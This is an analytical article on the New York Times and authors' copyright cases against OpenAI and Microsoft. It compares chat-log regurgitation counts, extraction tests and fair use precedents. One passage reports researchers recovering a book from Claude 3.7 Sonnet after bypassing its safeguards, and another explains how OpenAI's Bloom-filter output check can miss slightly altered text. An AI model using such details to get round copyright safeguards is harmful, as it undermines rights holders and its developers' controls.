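The Copilot logs are a poor sample for measuring how often Copilot copies books, though Microsoft argues that Shan found "virtually no regurgitation outside of his lab". In *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the book and news counts come from the same 8.2 million conversations, which Microsoft selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites. Someone asking about a newspaper's website is unlikely to be asking for a chapter of a novel. The rate for books in all Copilot conversations could be higher or lower.

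### News in the Copilot logs

Microsoft filed a separate motion against the news publishers on the same day (MLex, *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims*, 2026). According to The Verge, Microsoft says the keywords it used picked out the logs most likely to contain the publishers' work.

According to Abu-Fadel, Microsoft told the court that the publishers' expert had found 59,545 logs that shared at least 16 words with news content used to ground Copilot's answers. That is 0.73% of the logs. An expert for CIR identified 51 instances of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with CIR's reporting, or about 0.0006%.

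It is unclear whether the 59,545 are conversations or single answers. Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI system drafted and editors revised, refers to logs. The Japanese report *マイクロソフト、Copilotログ820万件で記事再現は限定的と主張 ニューヨーク・タイムズ訴訟で反論* (久遠, 2026) refers to responses. If they are responses, some conversations probably contain more than one, so the share of conversations with a match would be below 0.73%.

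Microsoft argues that finding so few matches in logs chosen for their news content strengthens its case. That is reasonable for the rate of matches, which should be lower in conversations unrelated to the publishers. But the selected logs alone contain 59,545 matches, and searching the rest could only add to that total. The Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, rejected Microsoft's conclusion, saying that evidence from discovery shows the companies used Times journalism to build products that can replace the newspaper.

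### Why the Copilot rate for news is so much higher

The rate of 0.73% is about 6,000 times OpenAI's 0.00012%. Suppose a user asks Copilot what a newspaper's website says about the Carrow Island ferry. Copilot fetches the article, begins its answer with the copied sentence "The ferry to Carrow Island stopped running on Tuesday after inspectors found rust in both engines," and paraphrases the rest. Those 16 words are enough for the publishers' expert to count the conversation.

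If ChatGPT gave the same answer, it probably wouldn't be among OpenAI's 24 reproductions. Conversations about a newspaper's website make up a much smaller share of OpenAI's sample, and 16 words may be below the threshold used by OpenAI's expert, who may also have excluded text that ChatGPT had fetched from the web.

Microsoft's choice of logs must account for some of the gap, but how much depends on how many Copilot conversations it chose from. If it chose from a billion, and the conversations it left out contained no matches, the overall rate would be about 0.006%, or 50 times OpenAI's rate of 0.00012%. For the two rates to be equal, Microsoft would have had to choose from about 50 billion conversations. OpenAI's entire archive is in the tens of billions, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

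The results also depend on which text is searched for keywords. The protocol for comparing two samples of ChatGPT logs, in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, limits the keyword search to users' prompts. Public accounts of the Copilot selection do not say whether Microsoft also searched Copilot's answers. If it did, a conversation could have been selected just because an answer linked to a newspaper article. The set would then contain a very high proportion of conversations in which Copilot had just fetched an article.

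With a threshold of 16 words, some of the 59,545 matches may be quotations from politicians or headlines followed by the newspaper's name. Microsoft could show how much this matters by reporting how many of the matches reach 30 words. The 24 book responses can't substitute for that count because they involve different works. CIR's 51 instances can't either, because they concern one publisher and are identified by "substantial overlap" rather than a word count.

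CIR's results allow a comparison for a single publisher. Its rate in the Copilot logs is nearly 80 times the 0.000008% that OpenAI reports for CIR in ChatGPT. This ratio is much smaller than 6,000, perhaps because "substantial overlap" is a stricter test than 16 matching words, but it still combines the effects of the selection, the test and the retrieved text.

The publishers' expert compared Copilot's answers with the content used for grounding, so the 59,545 matches are mainly evidence that Copilot copied from pages it had fetched. They provide little evidence of what the model memorized in training, which is the issue OpenAI uses its 24 instances to argue about. The matches do show that a chatbot can repeat the wording of news articles fairly often when it has retrieved their text, so OpenAI's figure shouldn't be read as a general rate for chatbots that search the web.

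The same may not be true of ChatGPT. Copilot uses OpenAI's models, but it may not share the word limit that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT's web answers. To find out, someone would have to search ChatGPT conversations that used the web for 16-word runs that match the fetched pages.

The book counts suggest that differences between ChatGPT and Copilot explain only a small part of the gap. Copilot's rate for books is about four times the rate that OpenAI's expert found in ChatGPT, and about ten times what the authors' side found. The keywords for news websites would have raised the number of book matches much less than the number of news matches. If Copilot were simply thousands of times more likely to repeat its training data, the rates for books should be much further apart.

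The version of Copilot may also affect the number of matches. A version that summarizes the news every day would probably produce more matches than one that people use mainly for office work. Microsoft launched a redesigned consumer version with a personalized daily news summary in October 2024, and *Microsoft tries to keep its consumer Copilot out of New York Times* (2025) reports on its effort to exclude that product from the case. It is unclear from the public accounts of the 8.2 million logs which version they come from.

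### The counts side by side

Counts marked "about" are estimates from the rates that OpenAI reports. The Copilot rates divide each count by 8.2 million conversations.

| Who searched | Logs | Works | What counted as a match | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT | News Plaintiffs' articles | Verbatim; minimum length not public | 24 | 0.00012% |
| Expert for the Times and Daily News plaintiffs | ChatGPT, probably 20 million | Their articles | Not public | About 22 | 0.00011% |
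| Ziff Davis's expert | ChatGPT, 20 or 108 million | Its articles | Not public | About 4 or 22 | 0.00002% |
| CIR's expert | ChatGPT, probably 108 million | Its articles | Not public | About 9 | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept's expert | ChatGPT, probably 108 million | Its articles | Not public | About 2 | 0.000002% |
| All experts' opening reports in the news cases | 108 million ChatGPT | News Plaintiffs' articles | Varied | 68 | 0.00006% |
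| OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT | 212 books | Verbatim or nearly so; minimum length not public | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Authors' side | 108 million ChatGPT | Authors' books | Not public | 31 | 0.00003% |
| Publishers' expert | 8.2 million selected Copilot | News content used for grounding | At least 16 shared words | 59,545 | 0.73% |
| CIR's expert | 8.2 million selected Copilot | CIR's reporting | "Substantial overlap" | 51 | 0.0006% |
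| Authors' expert | 8.2 million Copilot, apparently the same set | 212 books | At least 30 shared words | 24 | 0.00029% |

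## Tests that try to make the models reproduce articles

Experts on both sides ran extraction tests, in which they tried to get the models to reproduce articles or books and compared the answers with the originals. These tests measure how much of the publishers' text the models can reproduce, while the log searches measure how often ChatGPT gave copied text to people who were using it for their own purposes.

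A model might be able to reproduce 100,000 articles even if no copies appear in the logs, because users may never ask for them. Extraction tests, in turn, can't show how often an ordinary user would receive the same text, because the expert chooses what to ask and how many times to ask it.

A successful extraction is stronger evidence than a failed one. A failure may only mean that the expert used the wrong prompts, whereas a long exact match is very hard to explain without memorization. A model that guessed each next word of an unfamiliar article correctly half the time would get 40 words in a row about once in a trillion attempts. But it would get 16 in a row about once in 65,000 attempts, so an expert who ran 250 million prompts would expect nearly 4,000 matches of that length by chance. OpenAI doesn't give the minimum length that counted as a match in any of the tests in its briefs.

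### The examples in the Times's complaint

Exhibit J, the set of examples attached to the Times's 2023 complaint, also came from an extraction test. OpenAI's website dismisses the results as "forced regurgitation", but that is a weak answer to the claim that the models had memorized the articles. Even with a contrived prompt, a model can't continue an article word for word for several paragraphs unless it has memorized the text or received it from the user or the web.

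Exhibit J contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often the attempts succeeded. A hundred passages would suggest that the models had memorized much of what the Times tried if they came from 200 attempts, but only a rare fault if they came from 100,000. In March 2026 OpenAI sought the prompts and outputs behind the examples and asked Magistrate Judge Wang for permission to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

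OpenAI may once have had some of this information itself. If the consultant used the API, OpenAI's API logs would have contained both the failed attempts and the examples. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI searched those logs for the examples, but redactions hide what it found.

### The tests on news articles

OpenAI's expert ran two studies of the models in the lawsuit. Experts for the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs and Ziff Davis ran much larger ones, and the authors' expert tested books. OpenAI reports the results below in its two briefs.

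| Who ran the test | Works | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 710 randomly selected articles | Over 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, with "adversarial" prompts | 19 articles, one from each outlet | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of the text |
| Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Those publishers' articles | Over 250 million prompts | Part of the text of under 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |
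| Authors' expert | The authors' books | Over 5.3 million prompts | Longest passage 1,899 words |

The study of 710 articles produced about 96 answers per article, and none was a copy. This result is hard to reconcile with the publishers' results if both measure memorization. If the publishers' experts could extract text from about 2.6% of all articles, a random sample of 710 would include about 18 of them, and the chance that it included none would be less than one in 100 million.

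The two sides must therefore have tested different things. OpenAI's expert probably used milder prompts, or may have ignored short matches that the publishers' experts counted. His result is fairly good evidence that people who ask about an article in an ordinary way don't get its text, but poor evidence that the models have memorized none of the 710 articles.

He ran about 500 prompts for each of the 19 articles in his study. OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of the techniques he used. The average of 2.3% would be about 18 words of an 800-word article, but with so few articles, the models could have produced the same average by reproducing about 2% of every article, or 44% of one and nothing from the other 18. Choosing one article per outlet also gives a small website as much weight as the Times, which owns more than half of the Asserted Works.

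According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used GPT models that the public can't use and settings available only through the API. OpenAI argues that even these "extreme attempts" recovered very little.

This is a small share of the archive, but it may be a large number of articles. The three groups of publishers probably own nearly all of the 10.8 million Asserted Works, since CIR and The Intercept are much smaller. If so, 2.6% is about 280,000 articles. That is an upper limit, because OpenAI says "less than 2.6%", but even a tenth of it would be more than a thousand times the 24 instances in the logs.

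OpenAI also doesn't say whether the experts tested every article. If they tested only half of them, the share of tested articles that yielded some text could be as high as 5.2%.

The 4.4% is also an average. For an 800-word article, it is about 35 words, or one or two sentences. But the average would be the same if the models had reproduced 3% of the affected articles in full and about 1.4% of the text of each of the others. In a group of 280,000, that would be 8,400 complete articles. Nothing in OpenAI's brief indicates that this happened, but an average can't rule it out. OpenAI doesn't report the longest passage reproduced from each article, which would be more informative.

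Surprisingly, OpenAI's own expert extracted a larger share of the text than the publishers' experts did. Averaged over all their articles, including those that yielded nothing, the publishers' experts extracted at most 0.11% of the text (2.6% of 4.4%). OpenAI's expert extracted 2.3% from his 19 articles, about 20 times as much. He may have counted shorter matches or happened to draw an unusually well-memorized article. The difference could also be due to his using 500 prompts per article, while the publishers' 250 million prompts work out to only about 23 for each Asserted Work. If so, more prompts per article might have raised the publishers' figures.

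### The test on books

The authors' expert made the models produce 1,899 consecutive words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this passage is 0.62% of the book, and that producing it took more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which depended on already having the text of the books.

The passage is longer than two 800-word newspaper articles, though it is a small percentage of the novel because the novel is very long. It is also nearly 16 times as long as the longest book passage that OpenAI's expert found in 20 million real conversations. This is the clearest example in the case of a model reproducing far more text in tests than one would expect from the logs.

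The length of the longest passage also doesn't show how much of the book the expert recovered. He could have extracted only this passage, or hundreds of separate passages of up to 1,899 words that together might make up a large part of the novel. OpenAI does not give a total for any book.

This result also can't be applied directly to news. If the expert tested all 212 books, he ran about 25,000 prompts per book, or one for every four words of a 100,000-word book, while the publishers' experts ran about one for every 35 words of an 800-word article. *A Game of Thrones* is also a much-quoted bestseller, unlike most newspaper articles.

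### What the two sides think the tests prove

The plaintiffs see extraction as evidence of what happened in training. The Authors Guild argues in its brief that training copies a work's word choice, syntax and sentence structure into the model. It quotes an OpenAI presentation that described "the training objective" as making the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. The objective does reward regurgitation in one sense, because the model scores best in training when it predicts exactly the word that came next in the original, and a model that had memorized every excerpt would predict every next word correctly.

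OpenAI replies that it instead judges its models by periodically measuring how well they predict text it has kept out of training. A model that had only memorized its training data would do badly on this text, so OpenAI says a good score depends on learning general patterns of language.

These accounts are compatible, because a model can predict unfamiliar text well and still have memorized a few hundred thousand passages that appeared repeatedly in its training data. The extraction results fit this explanation better than either side's broadest claims. The 250 million prompts drew text from only 2.6% of the articles, far fewer than they should have if the models held a usable copy of the whole archive. But nobody could have extracted 1,899 consecutive words of a novel if the models held only grammar and facts.

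The parties also disagree about whether tests under artificial conditions should matter to the court. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who supports neither side, argues that the court should look at outputs "under realistic conditions" (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). On that view, the logs are better evidence, but the extraction tests would be more useful to a court that wanted to know whether the model itself contains copies of articles.

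### How OpenAI tries to prevent copying

OpenAI describes four kinds of safeguard. Two reduce what a model memorizes, and the other two stop it from showing users what it has memorized.

De-duplication removes repeated passages from the training data, because repetition is a main cause of memorization. OpenAI says it has done this since at least 2019, when it was working on GPT-2. For models after GPT-3, it also looked for phrases that recur in otherwise different documents, such as a paragraph of a novel that many reviewers quote.

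OpenAI also designs the training process to discourage memorization. It avoids repeating an excerpt until the model has been through the whole training set. It also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. Both make it harder for the model to fit its parameters to the peculiarities of one text.

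After this stage, OpenAI trains the model to recognize requests for copyrighted text and refuse them. It says its internal evaluations found this training "enormously successful", and that it kept improving the technique in 2023 and 2024. Refusal training changes how a model responds, but it may leave memorized text in the parameters, and a different request could still elicit it.

The last safeguard, the output filter, uses a Bloom filter as its index because OpenAI's training data contain up to trillions of words, too many to compare with every answer. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a passage, a program puts it through several hash functions, which are formulas that turn text into numbers, and uses those numbers as the positions of the bits to change to 1. To check a passage from an answer, the program applies the same formulas and looks at the resulting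 positions. The passage is not in the index if any of those bits is still 0, and it probably is if they are all 1.

Mistakes happen when other passages have, between them, already changed all the same bits. For an index of *n* passages with *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the chance of a false alarm is about:

(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits per passage and seven hash functions, that is 0.8%. OpenAI hasn't published its own settings.

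A filter like this can block only passages in its index, and changing a word usually produces different numbers. It could therefore miss a passage that OpenAI had not included, or one that the model had slightly altered.

OpenAI chose the passages for the index by running tests on its models, so the index is partly a record of OpenAI's extraction tests. The News Plaintiffs describe what may be the same work. They say Project Giraffe searched the training data for their content, kept Times text with a "likelihood of regurgitation" above a threshold and discarded the rest. The number of Times passages kept would be very useful evidence of how much the models had memorized, but it isn't public.

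The publishers date some of Project Giraffe's work to May and June 2023, shortly after the Times complained to OpenAI about its use of articles. They say OpenAI did more of this work in 2024 and handed over some evaluations only after the deadline for fact discovery. They asked the court to make OpenAI produce or list any evaluations it had run since the lawsuit began. The court refused but left them free to ask again.

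### Whether the low count reflects suppression

The number of copies in the logs depends on how many people ask for an article's text, how often the model has memorized what they want, and how often the safeguards stop it from answering:

copies = requests × share memorized × (1 − share blocked)

Suppose that 10,000 of the 20 million conversations included such a request. If the models had memorized 0.24% of the requested articles and the safeguards blocked nothing, the logs would contain 24 copies. The logs would also contain 24 if the models had memorized 4.8% and the safeguards blocked 95% of the attempts. Nobody could tell from the count which case was true, even though the models would have memorized 20 times as much in the second.

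Conversations from before the filter can help separate the two explanations. The authors' search, which almost certainly included those conversations, found few copied passages from books, so the filter probably isn't blocking a large amount of copying. But this result doesn't rule out an effect from refusal training, which OpenAI says it was already using when ChatGPT launched.

In its account of the safeguards, OpenAI doesn't say how many requests ChatGPT refused, how many answers the filter cut off, or which safeguards were active during each extraction test. If its expert tested the 710 articles with the filter on, his result has the same ambiguity as the logs.

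The publishers' tests put some limit on how much recitation the safeguards could be blocking, particularly if the non-public models they used had no refusal training. If experts with access to those models could extract text from less than 2.6% of the articles, the models probably couldn't recite most of the archive even without safeguards, though they may well be able to recite parts of many thousands of articles.

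### Research on other models

Researchers outside the case have tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can run these models without a company's filters and read the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a passage gives the probability that the model will produce the whole passage. If a model gives each correct word a probability of 99%, it will produce a 50-word passage in full about 61% of the time. At 90% per word, it will do so about 0.5% of the time. An ordinary user would almost never see the full passage, but an expert who tried a thousand times would expect to see it about five times.

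Sag cites a July 2026 manuscript that uses such models, *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues. In the 2025 version, they found that even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few famous ones almost entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. An average over many books would have hidden this, which is a good reason to be careful with the averages in OpenAI's briefs.

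Several of the same researchers tested commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered nearly all of the same *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and more than 70% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without needing to bypass theirs. They got only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because the model eventually refused to continue. GPT-4.1 isn't part of the lawsuit, but its result has the same limitation as the logs, because a refusal keeps text from the user without showing how much more the model could have produced.

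Both studies are about books, and famous novels are the texts that models are most likely to memorize. The studies are evidence that language models can store long works, but they can't be used to estimate how often models reproduce newspaper articles.

### The study withdrawn in October 2026

OpenAI says on its website that the plaintiffs withdrew "one of the key studies they cited" after the company objected. The study, "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books" by the author plaintiffs' expert Tuhin Chakrabarty, concerned competition from books written with AI and was not an extraction test.

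OpenAI says the court granted its motion, which accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of failing to disclose that they had funded the study, but the judge did not rule on that accusation. The plaintiffs and the paper's authors had denied it under oath. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the plaintiffs had already announced on 2 October that they would no longer rely on the paper, and Judge Stein granted the motion four days later "without opposition". His order also struck out a supplemental report by Michael Lasinski, another of the authors' experts. The order applies only to the authors' class actions and doesn't affect the extraction tests on news articles.

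## How the count is used in the fair use dispute

OpenAI argues that it could lawfully train its models on news articles even if it copied them in full. The count of 24 supports one part of that defence, the claim that ChatGPT's users almost never receive the articles' wording. The count helps OpenAI far more under some of the four fair use factors than under others.

### The four factors

The first factor is the purpose of the copying. The publishers wrote their articles for people to read, whereas OpenAI says it used them to extract language patterns and facts so that a model could write new text. Courts call a use with a new purpose "transformative". The rarity of copied passages supports OpenAI's account, because it would be hard to claim a different purpose if ChatGPT regularly reproduced old articles. OpenAI also relies on *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the federal appeals court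 for New York discussed copying that provides a valuable service "without allowing public access to the copy". In this part of its brief, OpenAI cites the rates found by the publishers' experts rather than its own expert's count, probably because the publishers would find it awkward to dispute their own experts' figures.

But a low rate of verbatim reproduction is weak evidence of purpose. A company could copy articles to build a rival news service and still have a low rate if its software reworded every sentence. OpenAI therefore needs the judge to define its purpose by what the model learns in training rather than by what people later do with ChatGPT.

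The second factor, the nature of the original work, does not involve the count. It favours copying from works that are published and factual. OpenAI points out that the Asserted Works include sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which contain almost nothing that copyright protects.

The third factor is the amount copied. Using whole articles would normally hurt OpenAI, so it argues that the court should look instead at how much text it made available to the public. The count matters most for this factor because it is OpenAI's main evidence that very little of the text reached the public. OpenAI also needs the judge to accept that training required whole articles. It says a useful model needs hundreds of billions of words or more, from as many different sources as possible.

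The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the articles. If very few people receive an article's wording from ChatGPT, very few can be using those copies in place of a newspaper. To win a finding of no harm, OpenAI must also persuade the judge to disregard readers who get the same facts from ChatGPT in different wording, the fees the publishers might have charged for training, and competition from articles written with AI.

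OpenAI also offers evidence that the publishers haven't lost business. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' websites. He had too little data to do this for CIR and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall traffic. OpenAI adds that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. Goldfarb's study is better evidence than the subscriber figure, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT.

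Microsoft (2026) likewise argues in the authors' cases that training a language model is fair use as a matter of law, and it uses its Copilot counts in much the same way.

### What the court held in *Google Books*

OpenAI's main precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called *Google Books*. It comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Stein. Google had scanned millions of books without permission and let the public search them. For each search, it displayed up to three "snippets" from a book, each about three lines long. The court held that the scanning, the search tool and the snippets were all fair use.

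Google had designed the snippet display so that nobody could use it to read a whole book. Repeating a search brought up the same snippets, and Google permanently withheld one snippet on each page and one page in every ten. It turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because a single snippet might be all a reader needed. Even with much effort, the plaintiffs could piece together no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments.

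The court accepted that snippets would cause authors to lose some sales. Its example was a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year 1921 in a snippet and no longer needs the biography. The author may lose a sale, but only because the student wanted a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. The court required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the book for the fourth factor to favour the authors.

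OpenAI compares the 16% with the result of the publishers' own extraction tests, which recovered on average under 4.4% of the text of each article that yielded anything. The 16% is a maximum and the 4.4% is an average, so some articles in the tests could have exceeded 16%. An average of 4.4% is possible even if as many as 27% of the articles did so, provided that the rest yielded almost nothing. OpenAI's figures allow for at most 280,000 articles that yielded text, so up to 77,000 could have exceeded 16%, though nothing in the public filings suggests that this happened.

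Other differences favour OpenAI. Anyone with enough patience could have collected Google's snippets from a public website, while the publishers' experts used models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. The amounts of text also differ, since 16% of a 100,000-word book is 16,000 words and 4.4% of an 800-word article is 35 words. But the first 35 words of a news report often contain most of what a hurried reader wants, which makes a short report more like the cookbooks that Google excluded than like a novel. OpenAI would answer that such a reader wants the facts, as the student did.

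### Snippets and unwanted copies

OpenAI argues in its brief against the authors that it has a stronger case than Google did, because Google displayed text on purpose and OpenAI tries to keep ChatGPT from doing so. This is a good argument about purpose, but it is less helpful on the fourth factor, market effect, because OpenAI's intent doesn't change whether a reader who gets an article free from ChatGPT still needs to buy it.

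Google could also justify its snippets because they helped people find books by showing whether a book discussed what they were looking for. OpenAI can't justify its 24 passages that way, because it describes regurgitation as a failure that serves no purpose.

More importantly, Google's system had fixed limits, so the court could see from its design roughly how much of a book anyone could obtain. OpenAI's safeguards make copying less likely but don't set a maximum length, and in the authors' extraction tests a model produced 1,899 consecutive words of a novel. OpenAI therefore has to use records of past conversations to show how much text users obtain, while Google could rely on the rules of its software. Doubts about the sample and the search therefore matter legally in a way they wouldn't have in Google's case.

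In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit asked whether the system revealed enough protected text to compete with the book, not whether it revealed any. That test could help OpenAI, because 24 short passages in 20 million conversations would be far from enough. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that *Google Books* is distinguishable from this case and that a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, has undermined the fair use rulings that OpenAI cites.

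### The publishers' answers

The publishers can lose the argument about the 24 passages and still win the case. PPC Land reports that their motion asks for judgment on copying at five stages, and output is only one of them. The others include acquiring the articles, training on them and grounding answers in them. The original public version of the brief concealed the fifth stage. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) summarises a later version, which suggests that the fifth stage was trading the articles. The publishers allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine between 2019 and 2022, a kind of copying that a search of chat logs can't detect.

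On 23 October 2026 the publishers filed a 76-page brief opposing OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions. According to PayAuthors, they argue that the companies copied the articles whole, and that training and grounding have the same purpose as the originals, to deliver news to readers. They rely on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court held that a portrait based on a photograph, when licensed to a magazine, served much the same purpose as the photograph. The publishers say that copying for a shared purpose needs a particular justification, and that the companies have none because their own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without news articles.

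If the experts did say this, it weakens OpenAI's claim that it needed the articles. But a company could spare almost any single source from a training set of this size, and if it left out every such source, it would have little left to train on. OpenAI cites *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), in which a California judge reasoned that because training reasonably required a great many works, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using another.

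#### Retrieval and the news itself

ChatGPT's web feature, Browse, gives the publishers a stronger argument about purpose. Someone who asks ChatGPT what happened in Parliament this morning wants the same thing as a newspaper reader, and ChatGPT may answer from an article it has just fetched. The count of 24 does little to help OpenAI on this point because it may not include text from retrieved pages.

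According to PayAuthors, OpenAI responded the same day, saying that training and Browse are different. In its September brief, OpenAI defended Browse separately, as a research tool that takes facts from several pages and writes a new answer with links to those pages. It said users never see the excerpts ChatGPT receives from the pages.

A judge could accept the argument about training and reject the one about Browse. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in a brief supporting neither side that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

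#### Substitution without copied sentences

The publishers say a chatbot can replace a newspaper without repeating its sentences. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of offering a list of links (MLex, *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026). They also say Microsoft's records show that people click through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches. The size of the difference is redacted.

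Many people probably do use chatbots this way. The student example in *Google Books* illustrates the legal difficulty. If ChatGPT satisfies a reader by telling them a fact, the publisher has lost a visit but may have no claim under copyright law. OpenAI opens its brief with this point, arguing that the publishers can't stop ChatGPT from telling users who the New York Philharmonic's new music director is or how long an iPhone's battery lasts.

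Judge Stein accepted part of this argument when he dismissed CIR's claim over abridged articles in 2025, but he later let the book authors proceed with claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Hussain and Gordils (2025) explain in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that, in his view, the news summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, while a jury could find the book outputs substantially similar to the originals. He expressed no view on fair use. A text can therefore infringe without copying sentences word for word, but a summary of a news report infringes only if it takes more than the report's facts.

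The publishers also argue that AI will flood the market with cheap articles. They calculate that OpenAI's technology could generate a million 500-word news articles for about $6,800. This argument, known as market dilution, doesn't depend on the articles resembling the publishers' work, so the rate of copying doesn't affect it. OpenAI says copyright law doesn't recognise competition from new, non-infringing works as a harm.

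The publishers' remaining argument about harm is that other AI developers already pay for news. Axios, for example, discloses a licensing agreement with OpenAI in its article about the case. Sag argues that copyright owners can't control the market for a transformative use, and that licences for access to content or to avoid a lawsuit don't establish a wider market for training. This dispute is partly circular, because the publishers are entitled to fees for training only if the law requires OpenAI to ask permission.

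#### Who has to prove market harm

The publishers say that because fair use is a defence, OpenAI and Microsoft must prove they did not harm the market. OpenAI accepts that it has the final burden of proving fair use, but it cites *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), another Second Circuit decision, for the rule that a copyright owner must first identify a market that the law protects.

OpenAI complains that the publishers' experts criticise Goldfarb's study without offering one of their own. If the publishers have identified a protected market, they don't necessarily need one, because OpenAI has to prove its case and good reasons to doubt Goldfarb's study might be enough to defeat its motion.

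#### Claims over individual outputs

OpenAI says in a footnote that any claim over a particular output would need its own infringement analysis. On this view, some of the 24 passages could infringe the publishers' copyrights even if the training was lawful. The damages for those passages would be small for OpenAI. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 24 different articles, the total would be between $18,000 and $3.6 million.

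The claims over training involve far more money than those over the 24 passages. The publishers' experts say that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million articles. At the minimum of $750 each, damages would be about $4.7 billion if every article qualified and the court counted them separately. OpenAI disputes both conditions, but the difference in potential damages explains why it would willingly treat the 24 passages separately from training if that protected its training.

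The separation also causes a problem for OpenAI. OpenAI cites the rarity of copied outputs to defend its training, so it can't easily object when the publishers cite other outputs, such as close paraphrases, against that training.

### How other courts have treated rare or blocked copying

Judges have ruled in several cases about AI training. The best-known rulings concern what the models could produce, what their users could receive, and whether the resulting product competed with the originals, and they don't depend on how often copied text appeared in real conversations.

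In *Bartz*, authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books and could have recited them. He still held in June 2025 that the training was fair use, because Anthropic had used software to keep infringing text from reaching the public. He compared this to Google's limits on snippets. The authors hadn't alleged that any user received an infringing copy, and Alsup said their case would have been different if users had.

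The logs don't show whether ChatGPT's models memorised little or its safeguards blocked a lot. If Judge Stein followed the reasoning in *Bartz*, that might not matter, which would help OpenAI. But Judge Alsup had no copied outputs to consider in that case, and OpenAI has reported 24, so its case depends on their being too few to matter.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025). Meta had also tried to stop its models from reciting books, and the authors' experts could get no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. He found the training highly transformative. But he also thought AI could do serious harm by flooding the market with competing works, and he ruled for Meta largely because the authors presented so little evidence of this. Low regurgitation therefore resolved only one of the possible objections. The publishers quote his suggestion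 that the market for news may be especially vulnerable.

Axios reports that the Times says neither ruling applies, because the authors in those cases didn't show that AI outputs competed with their books. The Times also points out that decisions by trial judges in California don't bind a court in New York.

The law professor Edward Lee agreed with the outcome of both cases and has since filed a brief supporting fair use in this one. But Lee (2025) told a US Senate committee that a model that routinely regurgitates its training text might fail the fair use test "even in the training", because its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI can use the count of 24 as evidence that its models don't routinely regurgitate their training text.

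A company can lose a fair use dispute without reproducing anything for its users, as Ross Intelligence did in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas noted that Ross never showed the summaries to users and decided the third factor in Ross's favour. He still rejected fair use, mainly because Ross had used them to build a competitor to Westlaw. The Third Circuit appeals court also ruled against fair use on 29 September 2026 but distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

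OpenAI told Judge Stein in October that the *Ross* ruling doesn't fit its case. Its argument is reasonable because ChatGPT writes new text and people use it for many things besides reading news. The publishers can reply that ChatGPT competes with them whenever someone uses it to read news. Under *Ross*, finding no verbatim reproductions in the logs wouldn't have settled that dispute.

A court in Munich took a different approach in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025). GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT gave users the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, and that both these copies and showing the lyrics to users infringed copyright. It considered GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are both part of the New York case.

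German law has no general fair use defence, so the ruling isn't a guide to what Judge Stein will do. It does show that if memorised text were treated as a copy inside the model, the number of users who received the text would be mostly irrelevant to whether OpenAI had infringed, and extraction tests would be better evidence than chat logs.

### Expert evidence at summary judgment

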